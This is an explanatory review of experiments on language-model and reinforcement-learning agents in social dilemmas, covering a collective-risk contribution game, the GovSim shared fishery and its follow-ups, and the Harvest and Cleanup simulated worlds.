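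The study had four parts. Six copies of a model played together at eleven levels of risk, then played again with altered prompts. Next, each model played with five scripted partners, and in the last part two models were mixed in one group. Each condition had only ten games, so small differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

In every round, each agent received the rules and the full history of contributions, but not the pool's running total. The basic prompt never gave the player a goal, but it called the pool a "climate account", said that the group must reach the target, and mentioned the equal split twice.

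The table shows the average amount each copy paid over ten rounds at three of the risk levels, then the results over all eleven levels. The last column compares a model's average payoff with the best a group could have achieved at the same risks. That best payoff is 40(1 − p) when the risk p is at most one half, and 20 when it is higher.

| Model | Paid at p = 0 | Paid at p = 0.1 | Paid at p = 0.9 | Games reaching the target | Attainable payoff lost |
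|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok contributed about the fair share at every risk level above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Grok contributed far more, and its contributions didn't rise steadily with the risk.

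Gemini played perfectly at a risk of p = 0.9, but with the same play at p = 0.1 it lost 45% of what it could have earned. A test at a single high risk level would have missed this. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a collective-risk game in its set of tests for language models, but Huynh and colleagues point out that it uses only one risk level.

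Varying the risk isn't enough to show that a model ignores it, though, because a very cautious player might also contribute the same amount at every risk level. Huynh and colleagues calculated how cautious such a player would have to be, using a standard scale on which 0 means caring only about the average payoff. When p = 0.1, a player at 0.85 or above prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. A player at 1 or above prefers the certain 20 at any positive risk.

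The results at zero risk rule this explanation out. With no disaster to prevent, a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can justify it. Yet every copy of four of the five models contributed in this condition. Huynh and colleagues call such near-constant contribution a default, a term they use to describe the model's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk, so it did distinguish some risk from none, but it contributed as much at 10% risk as at 90%.

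### What success rates hide

Grok and Gemini both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's copies ended with 20 units each and Grok's with 5 on average. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target by about the seventh round, and each copy then contributed another 13 units that the group didn't need.

Qwen3-235B failed in nearly the opposite way. It contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds, then nothing in 95% of its decisions in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games. If every copy had repeated its ninth-round move in the tenth, all 110 would have succeeded.

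After nine rounds of fair shares, the pool holds 108 units and each player has 22 left. If the other five each contribute 2 more, the sixth ends with 20 by doing the same. If it keeps its 2 units, the group misses the target and the player expects to end with 22(1 − p), which is 19.8 at p = 0.1 and 2.2 at p = 0.9. The last contribution is therefore worth making at every positive risk that the researchers tested, even where the target wasn't worth pursuing at the start, because the earlier contributions can't be recovered.

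Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were enough. The round number therefore seems to have influenced its choice more than the pool did, though a player might also stop because it expects the others to stop. Qwen may have applied the familiar advice to defect in the last round, which is sound in a public goods game but not here. At p = 0.9, its groups earned about 2 units per player, half of what they would have earned by never contributing.

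GPT-5.6 Luna's 70% success rate is also misleading, though less so, because it includes the ten games at zero risk, where missing the target was the right result. At positive risk it succeeded in 77 of 100 games, and in all 23 failures the group was on schedule until the last round. Luna mostly skipped its final contribution when the others' fair shares would have been enough to reach the target. But players choose simultaneously, so two or more can each decide that the group doesn't need their contribution.

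### Does the prompt cause the contributions?

The basic prompt gives a model several reasons to contribute that are unrelated to payoffs. Huynh and colleagues removed these reasons one at a time.

Deleting the two mentions of an equal split didn't reduce contributions. Gemini kept contributing exactly 2 per round, an amount it could work out from the target. Grok contributed the full 40 units, leaving itself with nothing, and Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 to 35. Qwen reached the target in every game, but its payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

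The researchers then restored the equal split and replaced the loaded wording, calling the "climate account" a shared account and the target a threshold on which the outcome depended. Most models still contributed at zero risk. That changed only when the researchers used a new opening to tell the player that it was in a paid experiment and that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

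| Model | Paid at p = 0, neutral wording | Paid at p = 0, goal stated | Paid at p = 0.1, goal stated | Paid at p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A model without a stated goal may take reaching 120 to be its task, and stating a goal corrects the misunderstanding. This is a likelier explanation of the second column than generous models turning selfish on command, because even a generous player would keep its money at zero risk, when nobody gains from the contribution. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal and no prompt that asked for the highest group payoff, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from having any goal and how much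 from having a selfish one. Li and Shirado's public goods experiments gave no goal either, so some of the generosity they recorded may come from the same misunderstanding.

Even with the goal stated, only Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. It still played poorly at low risk, because its average contribution of 7.7 units was too small to reach the target and more than a player should contribute if the target will be missed. Claude and Gemini contributed their fair share at both low and high risk. Since they now contributed almost nothing at zero risk, strong caution could explain their behaviour.

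Three of the models could evidently work out which choice had the higher average payoff. In separate calls that didn't affect the game, the researchers asked one player to compare paying 2 units every round and reaching the target with paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At p = 0.1 they nearly always said that paying nothing had the higher average payoff, but the players who gave these answers paid almost as much at that risk (20.1 units) as at p = 0.9 (20.3).

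This gap is suggestive at best. The question gave both outcomes, so the model only had to compare two numbers, but when asked for a move it had to find the comparison itself. A cautious player could also know which plan has the higher average payoff and still choose the safe one. Qwen answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, whatever the risk, but still paid for nine rounds.

### Partners who follow a script

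When six copies of a model play together, its response to the risk is hard to separate from its response to the other players. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed each model with five programs that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the researchers could compute the best possible play exactly by checking all 59,049 sequences of ten moves.

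A model should contribute nothing if its partners never contribute, because the target is then out of reach, or if they always contribute 4 units, because they then reach it without help. Yet the models contributed something in every one of the 1,000 scripted games. They played optimally in 186 games, and in each, their usual contribution of 20 units happened to be the right amount.

The models weren't told that their partners were programs, and paying for a few rounds to see how others respond can be sensible. Contributions made after the outcome is settled, usually after round six, are a fairer test. By then, partners who pay 4 have filled the pool, and a group whose other members pay nothing can no longer fill it, so any later contribution is wasted whatever the partners do. The table gives the units each model paid per game before and after that point.

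| Model | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost completely stopped contributing once it was pointless, so they did not follow their default blindly. They kept track of the pool even though they had to add it up themselves. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, but it takes very little arithmetic to see that five partners have contributed nothing for six rounds.

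For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed amounts. The risk of disaster, alone or in combination with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player that always made the best response. Grok's contributions depended mostly on its first move, which it tended to repeat. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games.

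### One unreliable player

Groups of six Gemini copies reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Gemini's precision makes it fragile. After nine rounds of exact fair shares, the pool stands at 108 and the group needs 2 units from each of the six players. At that point in the mixed games, Gemini contributed nothing in 0.1% of its decisions and Qwen in 92%. Claude Haiku tended to contribute slightly more than its share, which looks wasteful in self-play but protects the group against an unreliable partner. Five copies of it with one Qwen succeeded in all 30 games because the surplus covered the gap.

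Grok's excess contributions could also help a group succeed. Five copies of Qwen and one of Grok reached the target in 25 of 30 games, whereas six copies of Qwen had always failed at the same risk levels. But the other models took advantage of such partners by contributing less. Luna contributed an average of 10.5 units with five copies of Grok, compared with 19.1 with five copies of another model. Claude and Gemini also contributed less, mostly by stopping once the pool was full.

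### Which models get copied

All six players in a group share the same pool and face the same disaster, so those who contribute less end up with more. If companies replace agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more, they could spread models that contribute less. Huynh and colleagues simulated this possibility using the payoffs from their recorded games.

In the simulation, an agent compares its average earnings with those of a randomly chosen agent. It copies the other's model with 50% probability if they earn the same, and 73% if the other earns one unit more. Occasionally a new model enters. The simulation measures the share of time each model makes up the whole population.

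When the population was a single group of six, Qwen prevailed most often at all three risks, 89% of the time at p = 0.1, 66% at p = 0.5 and 47% at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, while groups of a randomly chosen model would have reached it 76% of the time. When the population was 30 agents randomly divided into groups of six, Gemini prevailed almost all the time at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

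The payoffs at p = 0.9 show how population size can reverse the result. In a group of five Geminis and one Qwen, Qwen earned an average of 9.52 and each Gemini 9.16. Both did badly, but if this group is the whole population, Qwen is ahead, and a Gemini agent that compares itself with Qwen will probably copy it. With one Qwen among 30 agents, a given Gemini shares a group with it only 5 times in 29 and otherwise earns 20. Its average is about 18.1, far above Qwen's 9.52, so it has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of copying Qwen. The result reverses at a population of only seven or eight.

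At p = 0.1, Qwen won in both population sizes. Missing the target lowers expected earnings only slightly at that risk, and Qwen kept its last 2 units. However, its groups earned 19.5 per player when they could have earned 36 by never contributing.

These winners depend on which models are available. Luna won the larger population at moderate and high risk when Gemini was removed, and won the single group when Qwen was removed. The winners also depend on the prompt, because the simulation used only games with the basic wording, and the share of Qwen's copies that skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies selection in much larger groups, using a version of the game with only two options.

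## The shared fishery: keeping a resource from running out

In the games so far, agents contribute to a shared pool, but in a common-pool resource game they take from one, and they cooperate by taking less than they could. Fishing grounds and public pastures are typical common-pool resources. Like a flood defence, they are open to everyone nearby, but a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to the others, whereas a flood defence protects ten houses as well as it protects one. The fish left in the water also breed, so this month's catch affects next month's stock.

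*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in charge of such a fishery in a simulation called GovSim. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each month five agents choose how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. The table shows the stock at the start of each month if each of the five agents tries to catch the same amount every month.

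| Catch wanted per agent | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Tons caught per agent in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 11 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 39 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing indefinitely. If each tries to catch 12 tons, they need 60 tons in the third month but find only 40. The sustainability threshold, which is the most the group can take without shrinking the stock, is half the current stock. It falls as the stock falls, so when the lake holds 80 tons, each agent can sustainably take only 8.

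### Hardin's ruin and Ostrom's exceptions

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will destroy it. In his example, a herdsman who adds an animal to a common pasture gets the whole benefit, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Agents sharing the lake face a similar temptation. Suppose the lake is full and four agents take 10 tons each, but the fifth takes 11. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so next month the group can catch only 48 tons, instead of 50, if the lake is to refill. If all five share that cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, and the agent that overfished is still 0.6 tons ahead.

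However, the overfisher's gain depends on the others cutting back. If they keep taking 10 tons each, the overfisher can refill the lake only by taking 8 itself, and it then loses more than it gained. An agent that empties the lake at once while the others take 10 gets 60 tons, but with restraint it could have caught that much in six months and kept fishing. So even a selfish agent, if it is patient, does best to hold back when it expects the others to do the same.

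An agent that expects the others to take everything should do the same. When requests exceed the stock, GovSim hands out the fish ton by ton, at random, to agents that still want more. Against four agents that ask for the whole lake, an agent gets about 20 tons if it also asks for everything and at most 10 if it asks for 10. Played over many months, the fishery therefore resembles the stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone holds back and another in which everyone takes as much as possible.

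Real communities often avoid the ruin that Hardin predicted. In *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom points to large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. These studies challenge the assumption that governments always protect such resources better than their users do.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features associated with success, including clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it, and shares that suit local conditions and match what users must contribute. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, and monitors check both the resource and the users' behaviour. These findings are consistent with Hardin's arithmetic, because his herdsmen can add animals as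 they please, whereas these communities had rules about who could harvest and how much.

### GovSim in 2024

In GovSim, five copies of one model play fishers with names such as John and Kate. The prompt gives each the goal of optimising its income over many months and doesn't mention a final month. Each month, the agents choose their catches in private, a mayor announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it freely. The fixed membership and public reports resemble two of Ostrom's conditions, but the agents cannot fine anyone or make an agreement binding.

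Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic in different settings. In one, shepherds send flocks to a shared 100-hectare pasture, where each flock eats one hectare of grass. In the other, factories share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of it. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario, for up to 12 months. Their survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. The table lists every model with a survival rate above zero.

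| Model | Survival rate, fishery | Survival rate, pasture | Survival rate, river | Average of the three | Tons caught per agent in the fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% | 71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% | 56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 109 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 33 |

Most of the other models emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o had the best average, 53%, but it saved the lake every time and the pasture only once. A model that had worked out how the resource grows should have done about equally well in all three settings. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because agents have to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Even in the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught 71 tons each when they could have caught 120, because they left more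 fish in the water than they needed to.

The researchers also tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a greedy newcomer. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months together before a fifth agent joined, with a prompt saying that it just wanted money and didn't care whether there would be fish in the future. The average survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All five fishery groups still survived, and in one example the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after discussions with the others. None of the pasture or river groups survived, whereas one of five pasture groups and two of five river groups had survived without a newcomer. The drop therefore amounts to three runs out of fifteen. The original members may also have been unusually cooperative, because their prompt in this test said they cared about their village and its people.

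Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test with most of the original models, running each three times. Each of these models passed or failed as it had in the original study. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

### What talking changes

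Ostrom reports that in experiments with people, communication alone reduces overharvesting and raises joint payoffs, even though nothing the participants say is binding. Standard game theory predicts that such "cheap talk" will make no difference.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B, the share of individual catches above the sustainability threshold rose by 22 percentage points. Survival time fell by only about a month on average, which could be due to chance. In the fishery, GPT-4o's overuse rose from under 1% of catches to 32%, yet the lake still lasted 12 months every time. This is possible because restraint by other agents, or in later months, can make up for a large catch. Without discussion, GPT-4o's pasture lasted 4.0 months instead of 6.6, and its river lasted 2.4 instead of 9.2. But Qwen-110B's lake and Claude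 3 Opus's river lasted longer without it.

When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level, so talking seems to have helped mainly by settling how much each agent should take. It could not help the weakest models, because they emptied the lake in the first harvest, before any discussion took place.

Curvo and colleagues mixed models to see whether a strong one could restrain a weak one. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini fished with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first but reduced its catch after the others objected, and the fish population survived in every run. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the population survived in one run of three, and with three or four it collapsed almost immediately.

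Four copies of GPT-4-turbo did worse than DeepSeek-V3 with the same partner, and their lake lasted 3.7 months on average. A sensible-sounding agreement may explain this. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the stock falls to 80. If everyone then agrees to take 10 tons, which is sustainable only when the lake is full, the stock falls to 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month. For the stock to recover, the agents have to take less than 10 tons each for a while.

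### Poor foresight or unwillingness to hold back?

Agents may empty the lake for several reasons, and the outcome alone does not show which one applies. They may be unable to calculate the threshold, or may not think about next month. They may also understand the danger and overfish anyway, out of greed or because they expect the others to. Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight for most of the failures. The payoffs give some support to this view, because agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons each and lost the chance to get 120. That is a bad result even for a selfish agent, but an agent with good foresight would also have emptied the lake if it feared that the others were about to.

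Separate questions about the fishery provide better evidence. The researchers asked each model for the largest catch per agent that would keep the stock from shrinking, and also how much it would catch.

| Model | Correct threshold, told that all catch the same | Correct threshold, not told this | Chose a sustainable catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 76% | 4% |
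| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 53% |

Claude 3 Haiku could rarely do the calculation. Llama-3-70B could, but it almost never used the calculation when choosing its own catch, and it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Bad arithmetic therefore explains Haiku's failures much better than Llama's. Across all the models, those with more correct answers also sustained their resources for longer, but this correlation is less informative because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

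Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated number of tons. Survival time rose by about four months on average across the three scenarios. In the fishery, Haiku and Llama-3-70B each went from no surviving runs to five out of five.

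The sentence contains no reward or threat of punishment, so an agent that had understood the danger and preferred to grab had little reason to change. But it also gives the threshold, which Haiku couldn't calculate. Llama could, so for Llama the sentence may have been a reminder to consider the next month. It may also have reassured an agent that assumed the others had read it too, or have looked like a hint about the expected answer. It didn't always work, as Llama still destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run.

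GPT-4o-mini is a clearer case of missing foresight. In Curvo and colleagues' tests, its agents took 20 tons each without the sentence and exactly 10 with it, every month. In a mixed group, one copy said it had taken 20 tons to get ahead but now realised the lake couldn't recover if everyone did so. A later explanation is weak evidence of motive, but GPT-4o-mini also reduced its catches after such discussions.

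Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with household trash, which the agents had to remove before it made their shared house unlivable. Although the mathematics was the same, eight of eleven models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three in the fishery. The researchers suggest loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that the models did the obvious thing in each case, which is safe when it means removing a lot of trash but not when it means catching a lot of fish. Llama-2-13B kept the house clean although it had calculated the fishery threshold correctly in only 1 to 3% of Piatti and colleagues' questions.

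Researchers can build universalization into how reinforcement-learning agents learn. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained such agents in a simplified copy of the fishery, with a discount factor of 0.9. At that rate, catching 10 tons a month forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons now, more than the 60 from emptying the lake. One set of trained agents kept fish in the lake for 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, but shared the fish unequally. The Kant-Q method instead learns a single action for all agents, and each caught 120 tons. This avoids the dilemma by design, because no agent can consider taking more than the others.

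### Newer models that write their own laws

The 2024 scores are out of date. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified GovSim fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In the standard version, 72.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds, compared with an average of about a fifth across all the models in Piatti and colleagues' fishery. The comparison is rough because the rules differ. None of the eight newer models was among the strongest of 2026.

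In Rehm's version, each agent needs 7 tons per round. It can cover a shortfall from its savings, but if they run out, it leaves the game for good. A full lake can supply 50 tons per round and the five agents need 35 in total, yet only 52.5% of the runs ended with all five still in the game.

Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the game and pass them by majority vote. The laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. The agents now had a say in the rules, as in Ostrom's communities, and a way to enforce them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

 

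In the standard lake, restraint serves each agent's own long-term interest. The same was true in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), where four agents shared a renewable energy reserve and each had the goal of keeping its own electricity on. Their overuse was self-defeating, so selfishness alone doesn't explain it. Rehm also created a lake whose capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which makes the choice harder. The lake eventually supplies only 28 tons per round, exactly enough for four agents, so a larger group has to lose someone unless it has savings to draw on.

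Agents starved in all of these runs without laws and in 97.5% of those with laws. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but across all versions of the lake they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen. Bad arithmetic can't easily explain that gap, since Qwen had written the proposal in both cases.

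This unwillingness depends heavily on how the choice looks to the voters. When Rehm put one expulsion law to repeated votes, 8% of votes supported it if the preview named an immediate victim and 55% if the expulsion would come later. In the shrinking lake, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. Groups that started with a shared treasury of 100 units also avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs, but in ten of those eleven runs the group kept all five members.

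## Cleanup, Harvest and Melting Pot: learning to cooperate in simulated worlds

In the simulated fishery, an agent shows restraint by naming a small enough catch. A real crew also has to find the fish, steer around other boats and notice when the stock is running low. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) that payoff tables leave out much of this because they treat cooperating as a single action. Real cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees. People see only part of the situation, and they can often watch what others are starting to do before committing themselves. They may also have to learn how to cooperate while still learning whether it is worthwhile.

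Leibo and colleagues built two simple video games in which cooperating is a policy that agents have to learn. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every picked apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a while. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself, and frequent firing counts as defection. During 40 million steps of training, agents learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

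In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperating means hunting together, which the trained wolves learned to do in two ways. Some met first and chased the prey as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

### Recovering a payoff table

Neither game has an action called "cooperate", so the researchers had to estimate a payoff table from play. They trained one set of agents in conditions that favoured cooperation (in Gathering, plentiful apples and short absences) and another in conditions that favoured defection. They then paired agents within and across the two sets and averaged the rewards over many episodes. This gave four payoffs: R for each of two cooperators, P for each of two defectors, T for a defector who meets a cooperator, and S for that cooperator.

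The game is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers meet the conditions used for a Schelling diagram, including greed, fear or both, and if 2R is greater than T + S. The last condition rules out games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

Most of the Gathering settings that met these conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. Agents learn the two games differently even when both have the same kind of payoff table. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, where it means aiming at a moving rival instead of picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where it means hunting as a pair instead of alone. A more capable learner may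 therefore become more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour takes more skill.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both of these games, whereas in the fishery a patient agent has more reason to hold back. The result makes sense in Gathering, because removing a rival benefits an agent only later, when the apples grow back and nobody else is there to take them.

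### Harvest: the damage comes later

The apples in Harvest are a common-pool resource. Agents walk around a map and pick them for a reward of 1 each, and an apple grows back only if other apples are nearby. In the version Hughes and colleagues used, the chance of regrowth at each step is 5% with at least three apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none.

The table shows how many apples an isolated patch of four apples in a two-by-two square would produce over a 1,000-step episode if agents kept the number of apples in it at a given level.

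| Apples left on the patch | Chance that each empty spot regrows, per step | Apples produced in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 2% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 15 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself can pick about 50 apples if it always leaves three, but only four if it strips the patch right away. When other agents are around, they may take the three apples it leaves. Picking the last apple earns a reward of 1 immediately, while the loss comes much later and affects everyone who would have used the patch.

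Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied an earlier version of this game with slightly different growth rates. They first trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest sustainably, so the delay can't be the whole problem. A lone agent bears all the damage it does, and nobody else's picking obscures the connection between its own picking and that damage.

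In the first of three phases, which lasted roughly 900 training episodes, groups of agents were poor at finding apples, so the apples lasted. In the second, they became good at it and emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents learned to remove each other from the game more often, not because they learned restraint. They did this with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. Even after thousands of episodes, the harvest was only slightly better than before the collapse, which the agents' own skill had caused. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

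The beam also let agents turn shared land into private land. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, while they stripped the rest. When all the agents could fire and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards, and on one map this advantage was permanent. A Schelling diagram of the trained agents showed that an agent got more reward by firing, whatever the others did, although the group got the most reward when seven agents didn't fire.

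### Cleanup: the work earns nothing

Cleanup is a public goods game in the same style. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. In Hughes and colleagues' version, each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans the river.

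Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. By the time it comes back, agents that stayed may have eaten the apples that its work produced. This makes cleaning very hard to learn by trial and error. In Harvest, by contrast, learners discover defection first, because picking an apple earns an immediate reward.

In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, standard reinforcement-learning agents that each learned only from their own reward reached poor outcomes in both Cleanup and Harvest. The language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax* showed that knowing more about the rules doesn't guarantee that agents will clean.

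### Adding guilt and envy to the reward

Hughes and colleagues then gave the agents something besides apples to care about. They adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent's reward becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead of the agent, and the second applies when the agent is ahead of others. The researchers loosely compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

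Agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be misleading. The formula instead uses e, a running total in which older rewards count for less. At each step, an agent's new total is γλ times its old one plus its latest reward, where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast older rewards lose weight. Every agent can see everyone's totals.

Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 2 each. With β = 0.05, a value that worked well, the leader loses 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4 per step to guilt. With α = 5, each of the others loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 per step to envy. These penalties continue as long as the gap does.

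Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, in groups of five.

| Penalty | Effect in Cleanup | Effect in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain; two agents clean steadily | Small gain when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even if only one agent has it |

A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns to clean, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat and so narrows the gap between its rewards and theirs. In Harvest, guilt gives the agent only a noisy signal about when to hold back, because the guilt depends on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples.

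Envy works through punishment. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. An envious agent has good reason to fine agents that are ahead of it. In Harvest, these are often the agents that have just picked too much, so the fine comes at about the right time to discourage overpicking. In Cleanup, however, fining an agent that stays in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

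When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequality gives agents an immediate reason to avoid actions whose harm comes much later.

Neither penalty is a complete solution, however. The fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of what the group had gained, much as punishment did among the o3-mini agents in the public goods game. Agents also gave up only a fiftieth of a point for each point they took away, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students gave up at least a third of a token per token in a typical punishment. Envy might therefore achieve less if agents had to give up more to fine others. Guilt didn't waste rewards in this way, but guilty agents were easy to exploit, and a large proportion of the group had to be guilty for it to work in Cleanup.

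### Giving everyone the group's reward

A simpler change is to give every agent the group's total reward, which turns the dilemma into a team game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Willis and colleagues, 2025) compared this common reward with individual rewards in six worlds. Its software runs entirely on graphics processors, and a billion steps of its simplest game took under three hours, compared with about 150 hours or more using earlier public code.

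The common reward led to higher group earnings in five of the worlds: Cleanup, two versions of Harvest, Coins and Coop Mining. In Coins, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent with an individual reward therefore gains 1 by taking the other player's coin, while an agent with the common reward gets −1 and learns to leave it alone. In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for 1 point, or mine gold with one to three others for 8 points each.

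The exception was Territory, where nine players claim walls by painting them. Agents with a common reward did worse there than selfish agents. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, since a shared reward doesn't show whose action earned it.

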